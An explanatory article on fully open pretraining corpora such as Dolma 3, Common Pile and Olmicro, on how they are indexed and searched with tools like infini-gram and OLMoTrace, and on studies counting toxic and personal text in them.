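# Fully open pretraining corpora as instruments for safety research

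## What a fully open pretraining corpus is and which ones exist

A pretraining corpus is the text on which a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Most developers keep this text secret, but a few publish it along with the trained model and the training code. Anyone can then count how often a fact occurs in the text, or remove some of the text and train again. Safety researchers use such corpora to find out where a model's knowledge comes from, including knowledge its developers would rather it did not have.

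### How a model gets from text to answers

In pretraining, software cuts the corpus into tokens and feeds them to the model in long sequences. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) so as to lower the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

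which is small when the model gave a high probability to the token xₜ that actually came next. Nothing in the formula separates a fact of chemistry from a turn of phrase, or from a telephone number that happens to stand on the same page. The model picks up whatever lowers the loss.

The Olmo 3 family of models, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), illustrates how much more data pretraining uses than the stages that follow it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and question answering, and a further stage uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It is trained to reproduce worked answers, then on pairs of better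 and worse answers, and finally with rewards for good ones, such as solutions that a program can check.

Mid-training makes up less than 2% of the tokens but matters more than that figure suggests. Ettinger and colleagues kept structured question-and-answer data out of pretraining and reserved it for the later stages, partly because such data tends to have an outsized effect on test scores. Someone who searches only the pretraining corpus for leaked test questions may therefore miss them.

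During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. With a series of checkpoints and a record of the order of the training data, a researcher can compare the model just before and just after it was trained on a given document. If the earlier checkpoint can already produce a fact stated in the document, the model did not learn that fact from the document.

### Open weights and full openness

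An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can run it, modify it and study its inner workings, but they cannot look up the data it was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Ai2's previous model family, defines the term similarly, requiring "training data, training code and well-documented recipes to support reproduction" alongside the weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, add a requirement for the Swiss model family Apertus that developers publish the principles they used to shape the model's behaviour.

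"Training data" can mean more than one thing, which affects any count. Ai2 publishes its current corpus, Dolma 3, both as a pool of cleaned text and as the mix used to train its models. The pool holds 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents, and the mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. About six in ten documents in the pool were therefore never used in training, while others were used several times. The 137 billion tokens of code in the pool, for example, became 409 billion in the mix. A phrase count meant to explain the model's behavior should come from the mix. Even the published mix is a reconstruction, as Ettinger and colleagues point out. It contains every token from the training run and lists each document that contributed at least one token.

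### From The Pile to Dolma

In 2020 EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, released The Pile, a corpus of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. In 2023 it released Pythia, a suite of models in several sizes, all trained on The Pile. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn internal states into words, explains why researchers still use Pythia. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, densely spaced over the first 512 training steps and then one per thousand steps up to step 143,000. All sizes use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and were trained on the data in the same order. Few later suites match this. Olmo 3, for example, has no public checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, by which point the 7-billion-parameter model had trained on about 4 billion tokens.

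BigScience, an international research collaboration, assembled ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes of text in 59 natural and programming languages. It trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on ROOTS in 2022 but released only part of the corpus. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a report on a French-English model suite, describes the arrival of ChatGPT that same year as a break with a research culture of shared data, a break that OpenAI had begun when it delayed the release of GPT-2. Meta's LLaMA models then made it common to release model weights without the training data. In 2024, Ai2 released both, with Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens, and the first OLMo, which *OLMo* (2024) documents.

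### What is available at the end of 2026

In the table, B stands for billion, M for million and T for trillion. ODC-By is an open licence for databases that requires only attribution.

| Corpus | Size | Licence of the data | Attached models | All training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 9.31T-token pool, 5.93T-token mix | ODC-By for the collection | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B) | Yes, including mid-training and post-training |
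| Common Pile v0.1 | 8 TB from 30 sources | Open licence or public domain, document by document | Comma v0.1-1T and -2T (both 7B) | Yes |
| FineWeb | About 15T tokens at release in 2024 | ODC-By for the collection | An ingredient of other models' data | The corpus is; the rest depends on the model |
| FineWeb2 | 20 TB, 5B documents, over 1,000 languages | ODC-By for the collection | An ingredient of Apertus | The corpus is; the rest depends on the model |
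| Apertus 1.5 | 15T text tokens for version 1.0, then 4T (8B) or 2T (70B) of text, images and audio | Permissive, set by each source dataset | Apertus 1.5 (8B, 70B) | Yes, but some image sets are lists of web addresses |
| Marin | A collection of datasets, not one corpus | Set by each source dataset | Marin (8B, 32B) | Yes |
| Nemotron | 6.6T tokens in the August 2025 release, with later additions | NVIDIA's own agreement for at least part | Nemotron Nano 2, Nemotron 3 | Only part |
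| Olmicro | 423B to 5.07T pretraining tokens, by model size | – | Five models, 275M to 2.7B | Yes |

An outside source, the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, records both the base model's data and the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 as released. However, according to Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the pool's repository holds only the web pages and academic PDFs, and users must fetch the code, mathematics and encyclopedia text from other repositories.

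In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out that the ODC-By licence applies to a collection but not to the documents inside it, whose authors keep their copyright. Their own corpus includes only text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. They dropped whole sources when they could not trust the stated licence, but concede that some mislabelled text probably slipped through. These restrictions left them with less text, so to train their model, Comma, on two trillion tokens, they used some sources up to 16 times. That repetition makes Comma an odd choice for measuring how much a typical model memorizes.

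Apertus poses a similar problem because of deliberate choices in how it was trained. Xu and colleagues used the Goldfish loss, a training rule that skips the prediction of a random subset of tokens to keep the model from memorizing long passages. When a website owner opts out of crawling, they also remove copies of the page collected in earlier years. Apertus is therefore useful for testing whether such precautions work, but it is a poor stand-in for models whose developers took none.

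Marin, a self-described open lab, shares its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that on most days one person kept the 32-billion-parameter training run going.

The eight corpora in the table overlap heavily, so a pattern found in two of them has not necessarily been confirmed independently. Dolma 3's web text comes from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and *FineWeb2* (2025) draws on almost 100 snapshots of the same archive. Apertus 1.5 took about a fifth of its text in the first two training stages from a filtered version of FineWeb2, and 15% of its text in the third stage from an NVIDIA code dataset.

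NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus is the hardest to classify, but it is not fully open by the definition above because NVIDIA has released only part of it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes by far the largest model in the group, with 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, and announces the release of the training data along with the weights. The datasets it lists are additions, including 173 billion tokens of fresh code and a set of legal texts. NVIDIA's model card for Ultra says "major portions" of the corpus are released, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a smaller model in the family, promises "the vast majority" of that model's new data. The largest single release, which accompanied an earlier family, contained 6.6 trillion tokens (NVIDIA, 2025). Researchers who find a phrase in a released dataset that went into training can conclude that the model could have read it, but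 failing to find a phrase doesn't rule this out, since it may be in the data NVIDIA kept back. The terms of use are also tighter. *EngGPT2* (2026), on a model that used one of the Nemotron datasets, notes that anyone who publishes a model trained on that dataset must also meet the licence conditions of Qwen and DeepSeek, the Chinese models that generated much of its text.

The newest suite is Olmicro, which Ai2 modeled on Pythia and released on 30 November 2026. It has five models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints, mostly one per thousand training steps. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explains that Pythia needed a successor because its largest model scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. This seriously limits its use in safety research, since researchers can't measure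 the removal of knowledge that a model never had. Even the smallest Olmicro model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Pythia is still better for comparing model sizes, because all its models were trained on the same data in the same order. The larger Olmicro models were trained on up to twelve times as much text as the smallest, so a difference between two sizes may come from the extra parameters or from the extra text.

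### What the weights alone cannot settle

Research on these corpora focuses on four questions. The first is how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the corpus. The second is how much of the text the model can reproduce word for word (verbatim memorization). The third is which documents supply hazardous knowledge, which could help someone cause mass harm. The fourth is whether the training data contains the questions that evaluators later ask the model (contamination).

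A model could pick the right answer to a four-option question about an obscure virology technique for several reasons. It may have trained on a web page that states the answer. The question and its answer may have leaked into the training data, in which case the score is weak evidence of what the model could do for a would-be attacker. The model may also have worked out the answer from ordinary biology textbooks that don't contain it, or it may have guessed, which succeeds one time in four.

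These possibilities call for different responses. If the knowledge comes from a few hundred pages, a developer can filter them out before training. If the model inferred it from general biology, removing those pages achieves little, and a filter broad enough to work would also remove much of biology. Asking the model more questions can show that it was probably not guessing, but not which of the other three explanations is correct. A search of the full training data can show whether the page or the question is there, although a search for exact words can miss a paraphrase.

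The same ambiguity has already affected published research. Ettinger and colleagues describe experiments in which reinforcement learning with spurious rewards improved open-weight models as much as training with true rewards did. Contamination is a plausible explanation, since mid-training data that included the test problems could produce this effect, but the models' developers had not published their mid-training data. Ai2 responded by releasing a reinforcement-learning dataset checked against all of Olmo 3's earlier training data.

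### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

Even with access to the whole corpus, a researcher's evidence that a text caused a model's behaviour can be strong or weak. The weakest evidence is that the corpus contains the text. This shows only that the model could have learned the behaviour from it, since a corpus of trillions of tokens contains a lot of text that leaves no visible trace in the model.

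Researchers using correlation look for a pattern across many cases, such as models answering more accurately about facts that more documents mention. But frequently mentioned facts differ from rare ones in other ways. They tend to concern famous people and places, and they have more related text from which a model could work out the answer.

Matching compares a model's output directly with the corpus. When a model produces a long passage that also appears word for word in the corpus, coincidence is implausible, and the match ties that output to that text much more closely than a correlation across thousands of questions can. But matching misses facts that a model has learned and states in different words. Common phrases also produce many matches, even though they did not come from any particular document.

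The remaining methods aim at the causal effect directly. Write D for the corpus, S for a set of documents in it, and A(D) for the model that results from training on D. The effect of S on the model's tendency to give answer y to question x is

Δ(S) = E[log p(y | x, A(D))] − E[log p(y | x, A(D without S))],

where the average E runs over the random elements of training. An influence function estimates this quantity without a second training run. It uses gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each parameter changes, to calculate how the finished model would shift if one document had counted for slightly more or slightly less. The calculation rests on approximations that may fail in large networks, so its results need checking against real training runs.

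Researchers can get those runs by retraining. They train one model with S and another without it, or plant invented text a known number of times and see what the model retains. Because the researchers choose what goes in, hidden differences between documents, such as fame, don't affect the comparison. Godey and colleagues inserted harmless text into the training data of every Gaperon model so that others could practise detecting it.

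The ranking reflects how well each kind of evidence isolates a cause, and it should not be applied too rigidly. A verbatim match of several hundred tokens is better proof of copying than a noisy influence estimate. Retraining is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices, and a comparison needs at least two such runs. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single eight-processor machine. The strongest evidence therefore comes mostly from small models, while for large ones researchers usually have to rely on counts, matches and estimates.

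## How trillions of words are made searchable

A program would take hours to count one phrase by reading through several trillion tokens, and a single study may need counts for thousands of phrases. Researchers therefore first build a corpus index, a data structure that counts or locates a phrase without reading the whole text. Many studies of open corpora use a suffix array, an index simple enough to work through by hand.

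### A suffix array for eight words

Suppose the corpus is "the cat saw the dog and the cat". A suffix is everything from some word to the end of the text, so this corpus has eight. The table lists them in alphabetical order. When a longer suffix begins with the whole of a shorter one, the shorter one comes first. The last column gives the word before each suffix.

| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix | Preceding word |
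|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat | dog |
| 2 | 8 | cat | the |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat | the |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat | the |
| 5 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat | cat |
| 6 | 7 | the cat | and |
| 7 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat | (none) |
| 8 | 4 | the dog and the cat | saw |

The suffix array is the second column: 6, 8, 2, 5, 3, 7, 1, 4. The index doesn't need to store the suffixes, because each number marks where its suffix begins in the text.

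All suffixes beginning with "the cat" are next to each other in the list, so a program can count them by finding where that block starts and ends. It looks first at the middle of the list, rank 4. The suffix there begins with "dog", which comes before "the" in the alphabet, so the block must start further down. Rank 6 begins with "the cat" and rank 5 does not, so the block starts at rank 6. A second search of the same kind finds the first suffix after the block, "the dog and the cat" at rank 8. The count is 8 − 6 = 2, and the second column gives the two places, words 7 and 1. The program can use the same list to count a single word ("the" occurs three times) or a much longer phrase.

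Each comparison halves the remaining part of the list, so a search among N tokens takes about log₂ N comparisons. For 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each end of the block takes 41 comparisons, and doubling the corpus adds one more to each search.

### infini-gram and the ∞-gram estimate

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora totaling five trillion tokens. Earlier systems stored a table of counts for every n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive tokens) up to a small n, usually five. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the table of five-token sequences alone would fill 28 terabytes. A suffix array takes less space and puts no limit on n.

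infini-gram uses seven bytes per token. Two bytes identify the token, which is enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 entries, and five bytes hold the pointer in the suffix array. RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data of Meta's first LLaMA models, has 1.4 trillion tokens and so needs about 10 terabytes. One machine with 128 processors built that index in about two days. The finished index stays on disk, and counting a phrase in it takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand.

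Building a suffix array is fast only if the text fits in the machine's memory, so infini-gram splits a large corpus into parts, indexes each one and adds up a phrase's counts across them. Someone with separate indexes of a corpus and its filtered version can also subtract the counts to learn how often a phrase occurred in the text that the filter removed.

Liu, Min and colleagues also used the index as a language model with no neural network in it. Given a prompt, it looks for s, the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus. It then predicts the next token w from what followed s in the corpus:

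P∞(w | prompt) = count(s followed by w) / count(s).

They call this the ∞-gram estimate because s can have any length. For example, the eight-word corpus doesn't contain the prompt "we saw the", so the method backs off to "saw the", which occurs once and is followed by "dog". It therefore predicts "dog" with probability 1. A model that used only the last word would favour "cat", which follows "the" two times out of three.

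On documents held out from The Pile, the ∞-gram estimate gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for counts of five-token sequences. Accuracy rose above 75% when the last 15 or more tokens of the context appeared in the corpus as a sequence. The method was good at completing long words, set phrases and names once they had begun, but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

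The same experiment gives a baseline for detecting copied text. For at least half of the tokens in these human-written documents, the six preceding tokens appeared in the same order somewhere in The Pile, even after the researchers had removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. Because people often repeat short sequences without copying, a match of six or seven tokens between a model's output and its corpus is not by itself a sign of memorization.

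### A smaller index

The last column of the table above makes a much smaller index possible. Sorting the suffixes groups together the words that come before the same word, so "the" fills ranks 2 to 4 of the column. Runs like this compress well. The column (with one extra row to mark the end of the text) is also enough to rebuild the text, so the index doesn't need a separate copy.

To count a phrase with this column, the search starts at the last word and works backwards. The suffixes that begin with "cat" have ranks 2 and 3, and the column contains "the" in both rows, so "the cat" occurs twice. These are the first two instances of "the" in the column, and they correspond to the first two suffixes that begin with "the", at ranks 6 and 7. From those rows, the search can continue to the word before "the", and so on.

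Computer scientists call such an index an FM-index, and biologists have long used it to search genomes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 83 terabytes of internet text this way in 99 days on one 128-core machine. They used the index mainly to look for leaked test questions. Their system works on bytes instead of words or tokens, keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and recalculates the others as needed during a query. The finished index is only 44% as large as the text.

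How much this saves depends on the comparison. Jiacheng Liu, who worked on both systems, puts the saving over the original infini-gram at twelvefold in his dissertation, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025). But the saving is about fourfold on DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 4.3 trillion tokens that both systems have indexed. The original needs about 30 terabytes for it, at seven bytes per token, while infini-gram mini's index takes 7.5 terabytes, according to *API Endpoint*, the documentation of its public search service. The twelvefold figure probably assumes a suffix array with one entry for every byte of text, whereas infini-gram has one for every token.

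Xu, Liu and colleagues also report that infini-gram mini builds an index 18 times faster than the best earlier software for FM-indexes, taking 324 seconds instead of 5,847 on an 8.7-gigabyte file. It isn't faster than infini-gram, however. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) timed both on FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token selection of educational web text. infini-gram finished in 61 hours, while infini-gram mini needed 22 hours for a fifth of the corpus and ran out of time on the whole corpus.

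Compression also slows down retrieval. To display a passage of 3,000 characters, infini-gram mini must rebuild it character by character, which takes up to 4.5 seconds on DCLM-baseline. Xu, Liu and colleagues say that searching for two phrases near each other is impractical with their index. Studies of factual recall often need such searches, because they count how often a name and the answer to a question about it occur together.

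### Searching for more than exact words

Ordinary search engines such as Elasticsearch use an inverted index, which lists where each word occurs. For the eight-word corpus, the index would list "the" at positions 1, 4 and 7 and "cat" at positions 2 and 8. To find "the cat", the engine looks for a position of "the" that comes just before a position of "cat". The lists grow with the corpus, so phrases made of common words become slow to find.

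Search engines usually rank documents with a formula called BM25, which scores each document by the words it shares with the query. Rare words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction keeps long documents from ranking higher just because they are long. The formula ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" score the same. BM25 helps researchers find the most relevant pages about a subject, but it doesn't count how often a statement appears in the corpus.

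Two earlier projects offered inverted indexes of training corpora: a search tool for ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM model, and *What's In My Big Data?*, which covered several corpora. *InfiniSearch* (2026), a paper on retrieval beyond exact wording, notes that these indexes either are no longer public or require users to run them on their own machines.

SoftMatcha 2 looks for phrases whose words resemble those of the query. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For a query such as "olympics gold medal", it first collects words similar to "olympics" and drops any that the corpus doesn't contain. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", drops every combination absent from the corpus, and does the same for "medal". Checking the corpus at each step matters because the number of possible combinations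 multiplies with every word, and almost none of them occur. With this and two other shortcuts, the number of lookups grows about 2.3-fold per query word instead of 5.2-fold. On FineWeb-Edu, 95% of searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

If cᵢ is the similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of a candidate phrase, the phrase as a whole scores

1 − log_β(Σᵢ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000.

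A phrase's score is close to the similarity of its worst-matching word, with a small deduction for the others. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Yoneda and colleagues accepted anything above 0.45 in their speed tests, so a search for "gold medal" at that setting would also return "bronze medals". A researcher who wants to count how often a fact appears still has to read through the matching phrases and decide which of them state it.

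Their results also show how much an exact search can miss. FineWeb-Edu contains "olympics gold medalist" 838 times, "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times, and the British spelling "olympic gold medallist" 22,506 times. An exact search for "olympics gold medalist" therefore finds less than 1% of these mentions. However, SoftMatcha 2 compares phrases word by word, so it doesn't connect "U.S." with "United States".

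Embedding search turns whole passages into vectors. It turns the query into a vector too and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest, even if they share no words with the query. With a multilingual model, those passages may be in another language. A neural network must first process the entire corpus, which takes a lot of computation at this scale. The results also tend to match the query's general topic rather than its specific claim. Every passage is similar to the query to some degree, so the number of matches depends on the similarity threshold the researcher chooses.

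| Method | What a query returns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | Every occurrence of a token sequence, with a count | Any other spelling, word form or wording |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | Every occurrence of a character string, with a count | The same, and in practice two phrases near each other |
| Inverted index with BM25 (Elasticsearch) | Documents that share words with the query, best first | Synonyms and, in the ranking, word order |
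| Soft matching (SoftMatcha 2) | Phrases made of similar words in the same order, with counts | Rewordings that change the order or swap one word for several |
| Embedding search | Passages on a similar subject | Differences of detail, and any definite count |

### From a model's answer back to the corpus

All these methods start from a phrase the researcher already has in mind. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 built on infini-gram, instead starts from a model's answer and looks for parts of it in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe its five-step procedure.

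The first step finds the maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and aren't part of a longer match. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or a line. An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible spans, but one lookup per starting position is enough to find the maximal ones. Suppose the model's answer is "saw the cat" and the corpus is the eight words above. The whole answer isn't in the corpus, but the search for it ends where it would fall in the sorted list, between ranks 4 and 5. The suffix that shares the longest beginning with the answer must be one of these two neighbours. Here it is rank 5, "saw the dog and the cat", so the longest match from the first word is "saw the". The lookup from the second word finds "the cat", and the lookup from the third finds "cat", which OLMoTrace drops because it lies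 inside "the cat".

Most matching spans are common phrases, so the second step keeps only the least probable ones. OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long spans and spans with rare words have the lowest products. Liu, Blanton and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

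In the third step, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more. In the fourth, it merges overlapping spans and combines excerpts from the same document. In the last step, it uses BM25 to rank the documents by how well they match the user's prompt and the model's answer combined. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data and retrieving the documents takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

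Merging can mislead readers. In the example, "saw the" and "the cat" overlap, so OLMoTrace would highlight "saw the cat" as a single match, although the corpus never contains it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) wrote their own version, SimpleTrace, for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, a study of how often models reproduce training text unprompted. SimpleTrace merges two spans only if the corpus contains the combined text. It also lets spans continue across sentence ends, and it ran about 19 times faster than their reconstruction of OLMoTrace on long verbatim passages.

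Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. A phrase may occur in thousands of documents, but OLMoTrace displays only ten, and a model trained without those ten would probably give the same answer. The model may also have learned the fact from a paraphrase, or composed an ordinary phrase without copying it. A match can therefore help researchers choose which documents to test, but it doesn't measure how the answer would change without them.

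When the software developer Simon Willison tried OLMoTrace with Olmo 3 in November 2025, the model got his employer wrong. The documents that OLMoTrace displayed shared phrases with the answer but had nothing to do with him. The tool can't explain a mistake like this. The model may have combined pieces from several sources, so the false statement may not appear in any single document.

### What it costs to index a current corpus

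infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation of its public search service, lists indexes for the full training data of three OLMo models and for several older corpora, including The Pile, but none for Dolma 3. Barmina and colleagues built their own index of the text on which Olmo 3 was pretrained. It occupies 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, or about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors. That is within reach of a university with a computing cluster, but it is a lot for one researcher with one question.

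New methods are reducing the time it takes to build suffix arrays. *Cascade* (2026) describes software that builds them on graphics processors 3 to 8.2 times faster than infini-gram does. The largest test used 238 billion tokens, about a twenty-fifth of Dolma 3. Faster construction doesn't reduce the storage needed, since a suffix array holds the same pointers however quickly it is built.

Looking up short phrases now takes fewer resources. In October 2026, *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) released counts of n-grams of up to six tokens over all of Dolma 3. The paper's own purpose was to improve a model by feeding it statistics about which tokens usually come next. The largest table in its experiments takes up 797 gigabytes and keeps only the most frequent continuations of each sequence. Six tokens are enough for most names and technical terms, but not for a sentence. Researchers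 also can't use n-gram counts to find which documents a phrase came from or whether two terms occur on the same page.

### Where phrase counts go wrong

An exact count of a string can be a poor measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. Some of the errors come from how the software splits text into tokens. infini-gram finds a phrase only where the corpus contains the same tokens, and many tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a line, after a space or with a capital letter. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count medical diagnoses, therefore searched for several versions of each name and combined the results. Barmina and colleagues likewise looked up each sentence under two tokenizations of its first word. infini-gram mini avoids the problem by matching characters, but it is case-sensitive, and a search for "cat" also counts "concatenate".

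Searches for two terms together are even less reliable. By default, infini-gram counts two terms as occurring together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other, and it allows at most 1,000. A long article that names a person at the top and their birthplace at the end may not count. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram estimates the total from a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. According to its documentation, this can produce a false count of zero for simple pairs such as "birds AND oil". Users can raise the 50,000 limit to 500,000, which makes false zeros rarer but doesn't rule them out.

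Searching for a name can undercount or overcount mentions of an entity. A country may appear as "U.S.A.", "United States" or "the U.S.", and a search for one of these misses the others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds up the counts for all known variants. That fixes the undercount but not the overcount that comes from ambiguous names. "Georgia" is a country, an American state and a first name, and a phrase search counts all three. Entity linking addresses both problems by using software to identify which Wikipedia article each mention refers to. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to count mentions of an entity under any name separately from mentions under one particular name. But the software sometimes fails to recognize an entity at all, so a count of zero may mean that the corpus never mentions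 the entity or that the software missed it. The study excluded such cases, which is reasonable but removes some of the rarest entities, and those matter most for studying rare knowledge.

Paraphrase and translation can only make counts too low. A page with the sentence "She was born in Warsaw" under the heading "Marie Curie" gives the fact without containing the phrase "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A French page with the same fact is not counted either, though a model trained on both languages may learn from it. Counting pages that contain both "Curie" and "Warsaw" would include the English page but miss the French one, because Warsaw is "Varsovie" in French.

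The remaining errors come from differences between the text in the index and the text the model was trained on. A count from the Dolma 3 pool instead of the training mix would be about three times too low for a typical line of code. Comma's corpus has only 464 billion tokens, so the model trained on the average passage more than four times during its two-trillion-token run. OLMoTrace's index for the OLMo 2 models leaves out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data, so it contains them once, although the models trained on some of that text again. To correct the counts, a researcher needs to know how often the developer repeated each source. The order of the training data also matters when a study compares checkpoints. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* therefore counts only the mentions that the model had trained on before each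 checkpoint was saved.

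## Inventories of harmful and private text in the corpora

Some studies of open corpora examine the text without running a model. They measure how much of a corpus is hateful, sexual or private, and identify which websites it came from. Each study needs a rule for deciding which documents belong in a category, and the published figures depend on that rule at least as much as on the corpus.

### The first counts

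Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, ran three hate-speech detectors on 5.8 million pages from a random 1% of the files in a late-2020 Common Crawl snapshot. The detectors were a list of hateful terms, a simple statistical classifier and a neural network trained on social media posts, and they flagged 6.4%, 4.0% and 5.2% of the pages respectively. Although these figures are close, the detectors often flagged different things. The word list found racial slurs, the statistical classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. The word list's 6.4% counts pages with at least three listed terms. Requiring only one term would raise it to 17.8%, and requiring ten would lower it to 1.2%.

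Luccioni and Viviano then tested a common quality filter, which scores each page by how easily a language model trained on text such as Wikipedia can predict it. The filter was good at removing pornography: 0.4% of pages in the best-scoring third contained three or more sexual terms, against 3.1% in the worst third. It was much weaker against hate speech. The word list flagged 6.2% of pages in the best third and 8.3% in the worst, the statistical classifier flagged 3.5% and 5.1%, and the neural network flagged 5.8% and 5.7%.

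In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran the same sixteen analyses on ten whole corpora rather than on a sample. They found duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each document and looking for repeated fingerprints. In The Pile, 66% of documents had at least one exact copy, mainly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. In RedPajama, 49% did. Copies affect every other count, since a hateful page that occurs fifty times is counted fifty times.

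Elazar and colleagues measured toxic language with a word list and with a classifier that marked a document as toxic if it judged any one sentence to be toxic. In C4, a filtered corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, the classifier marked 5.75% of documents and the word list marked 0.01%. Google had already removed pages containing words from a similar list, so the word list matched almost nothing, although hostile text that used other words remained.

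The word list flagged 17% of documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, the largest share of any corpus examined. Document length probably explains much of this, because a single listed word flags a whole document and the median document has about 4,600 tokens in peS2o, against 227 in C4.

### How many phone numbers are in The Pile?

Elazar and colleagues also searched for phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses, using patterns such as ten digits arranged like a phone number. They checked up to 100 matches of each type by hand in each corpus and multiplied each total by the share they judged to be real. The Pile had 58 million matches for phone numbers, and they judged 65% of the matches they checked to be real, so they estimated that it contains 38 million phone numbers.

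Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, repeated the count with stricter rules. A number had to begin with a valid area code, no further digit could follow it, and the surrounding text could not mention things like part numbers. After a hand check, they estimated about 278,000 phone numbers, plus 29,000 written with a country code, which is less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. They also checked a sample of the older detector's matches and found that almost none were phone numbers. One false match was 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which starts with the area code for Dallas.

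A hand check of 100 matches has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap between 65% and nearly zero. The two teams must have sampled or judged the matches differently. The later estimate looks more credible, but it may be too low, since neither team measured how many real phone numbers its rules missed. The two estimates for email addresses, which are easier to recognize, are much closer, at 19.9 million and 12.6 million.

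### Harmful pages and pages about harm

A word list can't separate a page that encourages self-harm from one that helps people recover from it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) introduces a taxonomy for making this distinction. It covers five subjects: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activity and self-inflicted harm. Within each subject, a page is "toxic" if it promotes the harm and "topical" if it discusses the subject neutrally, as a news report or medical guide would. All other pages are "safe". Mendu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label three million pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb.

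| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

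C4 has about half as much toxic text as unfiltered Common Crawl, and most of the difference is sexual content. Keyword filters work well on sexual content because pornographic pages use words that few other pages use. They work less well on health misinformation, which has much the same vocabulary as health advice. Hate and ideological harm make up a larger share of C4 than of Common Crawl.

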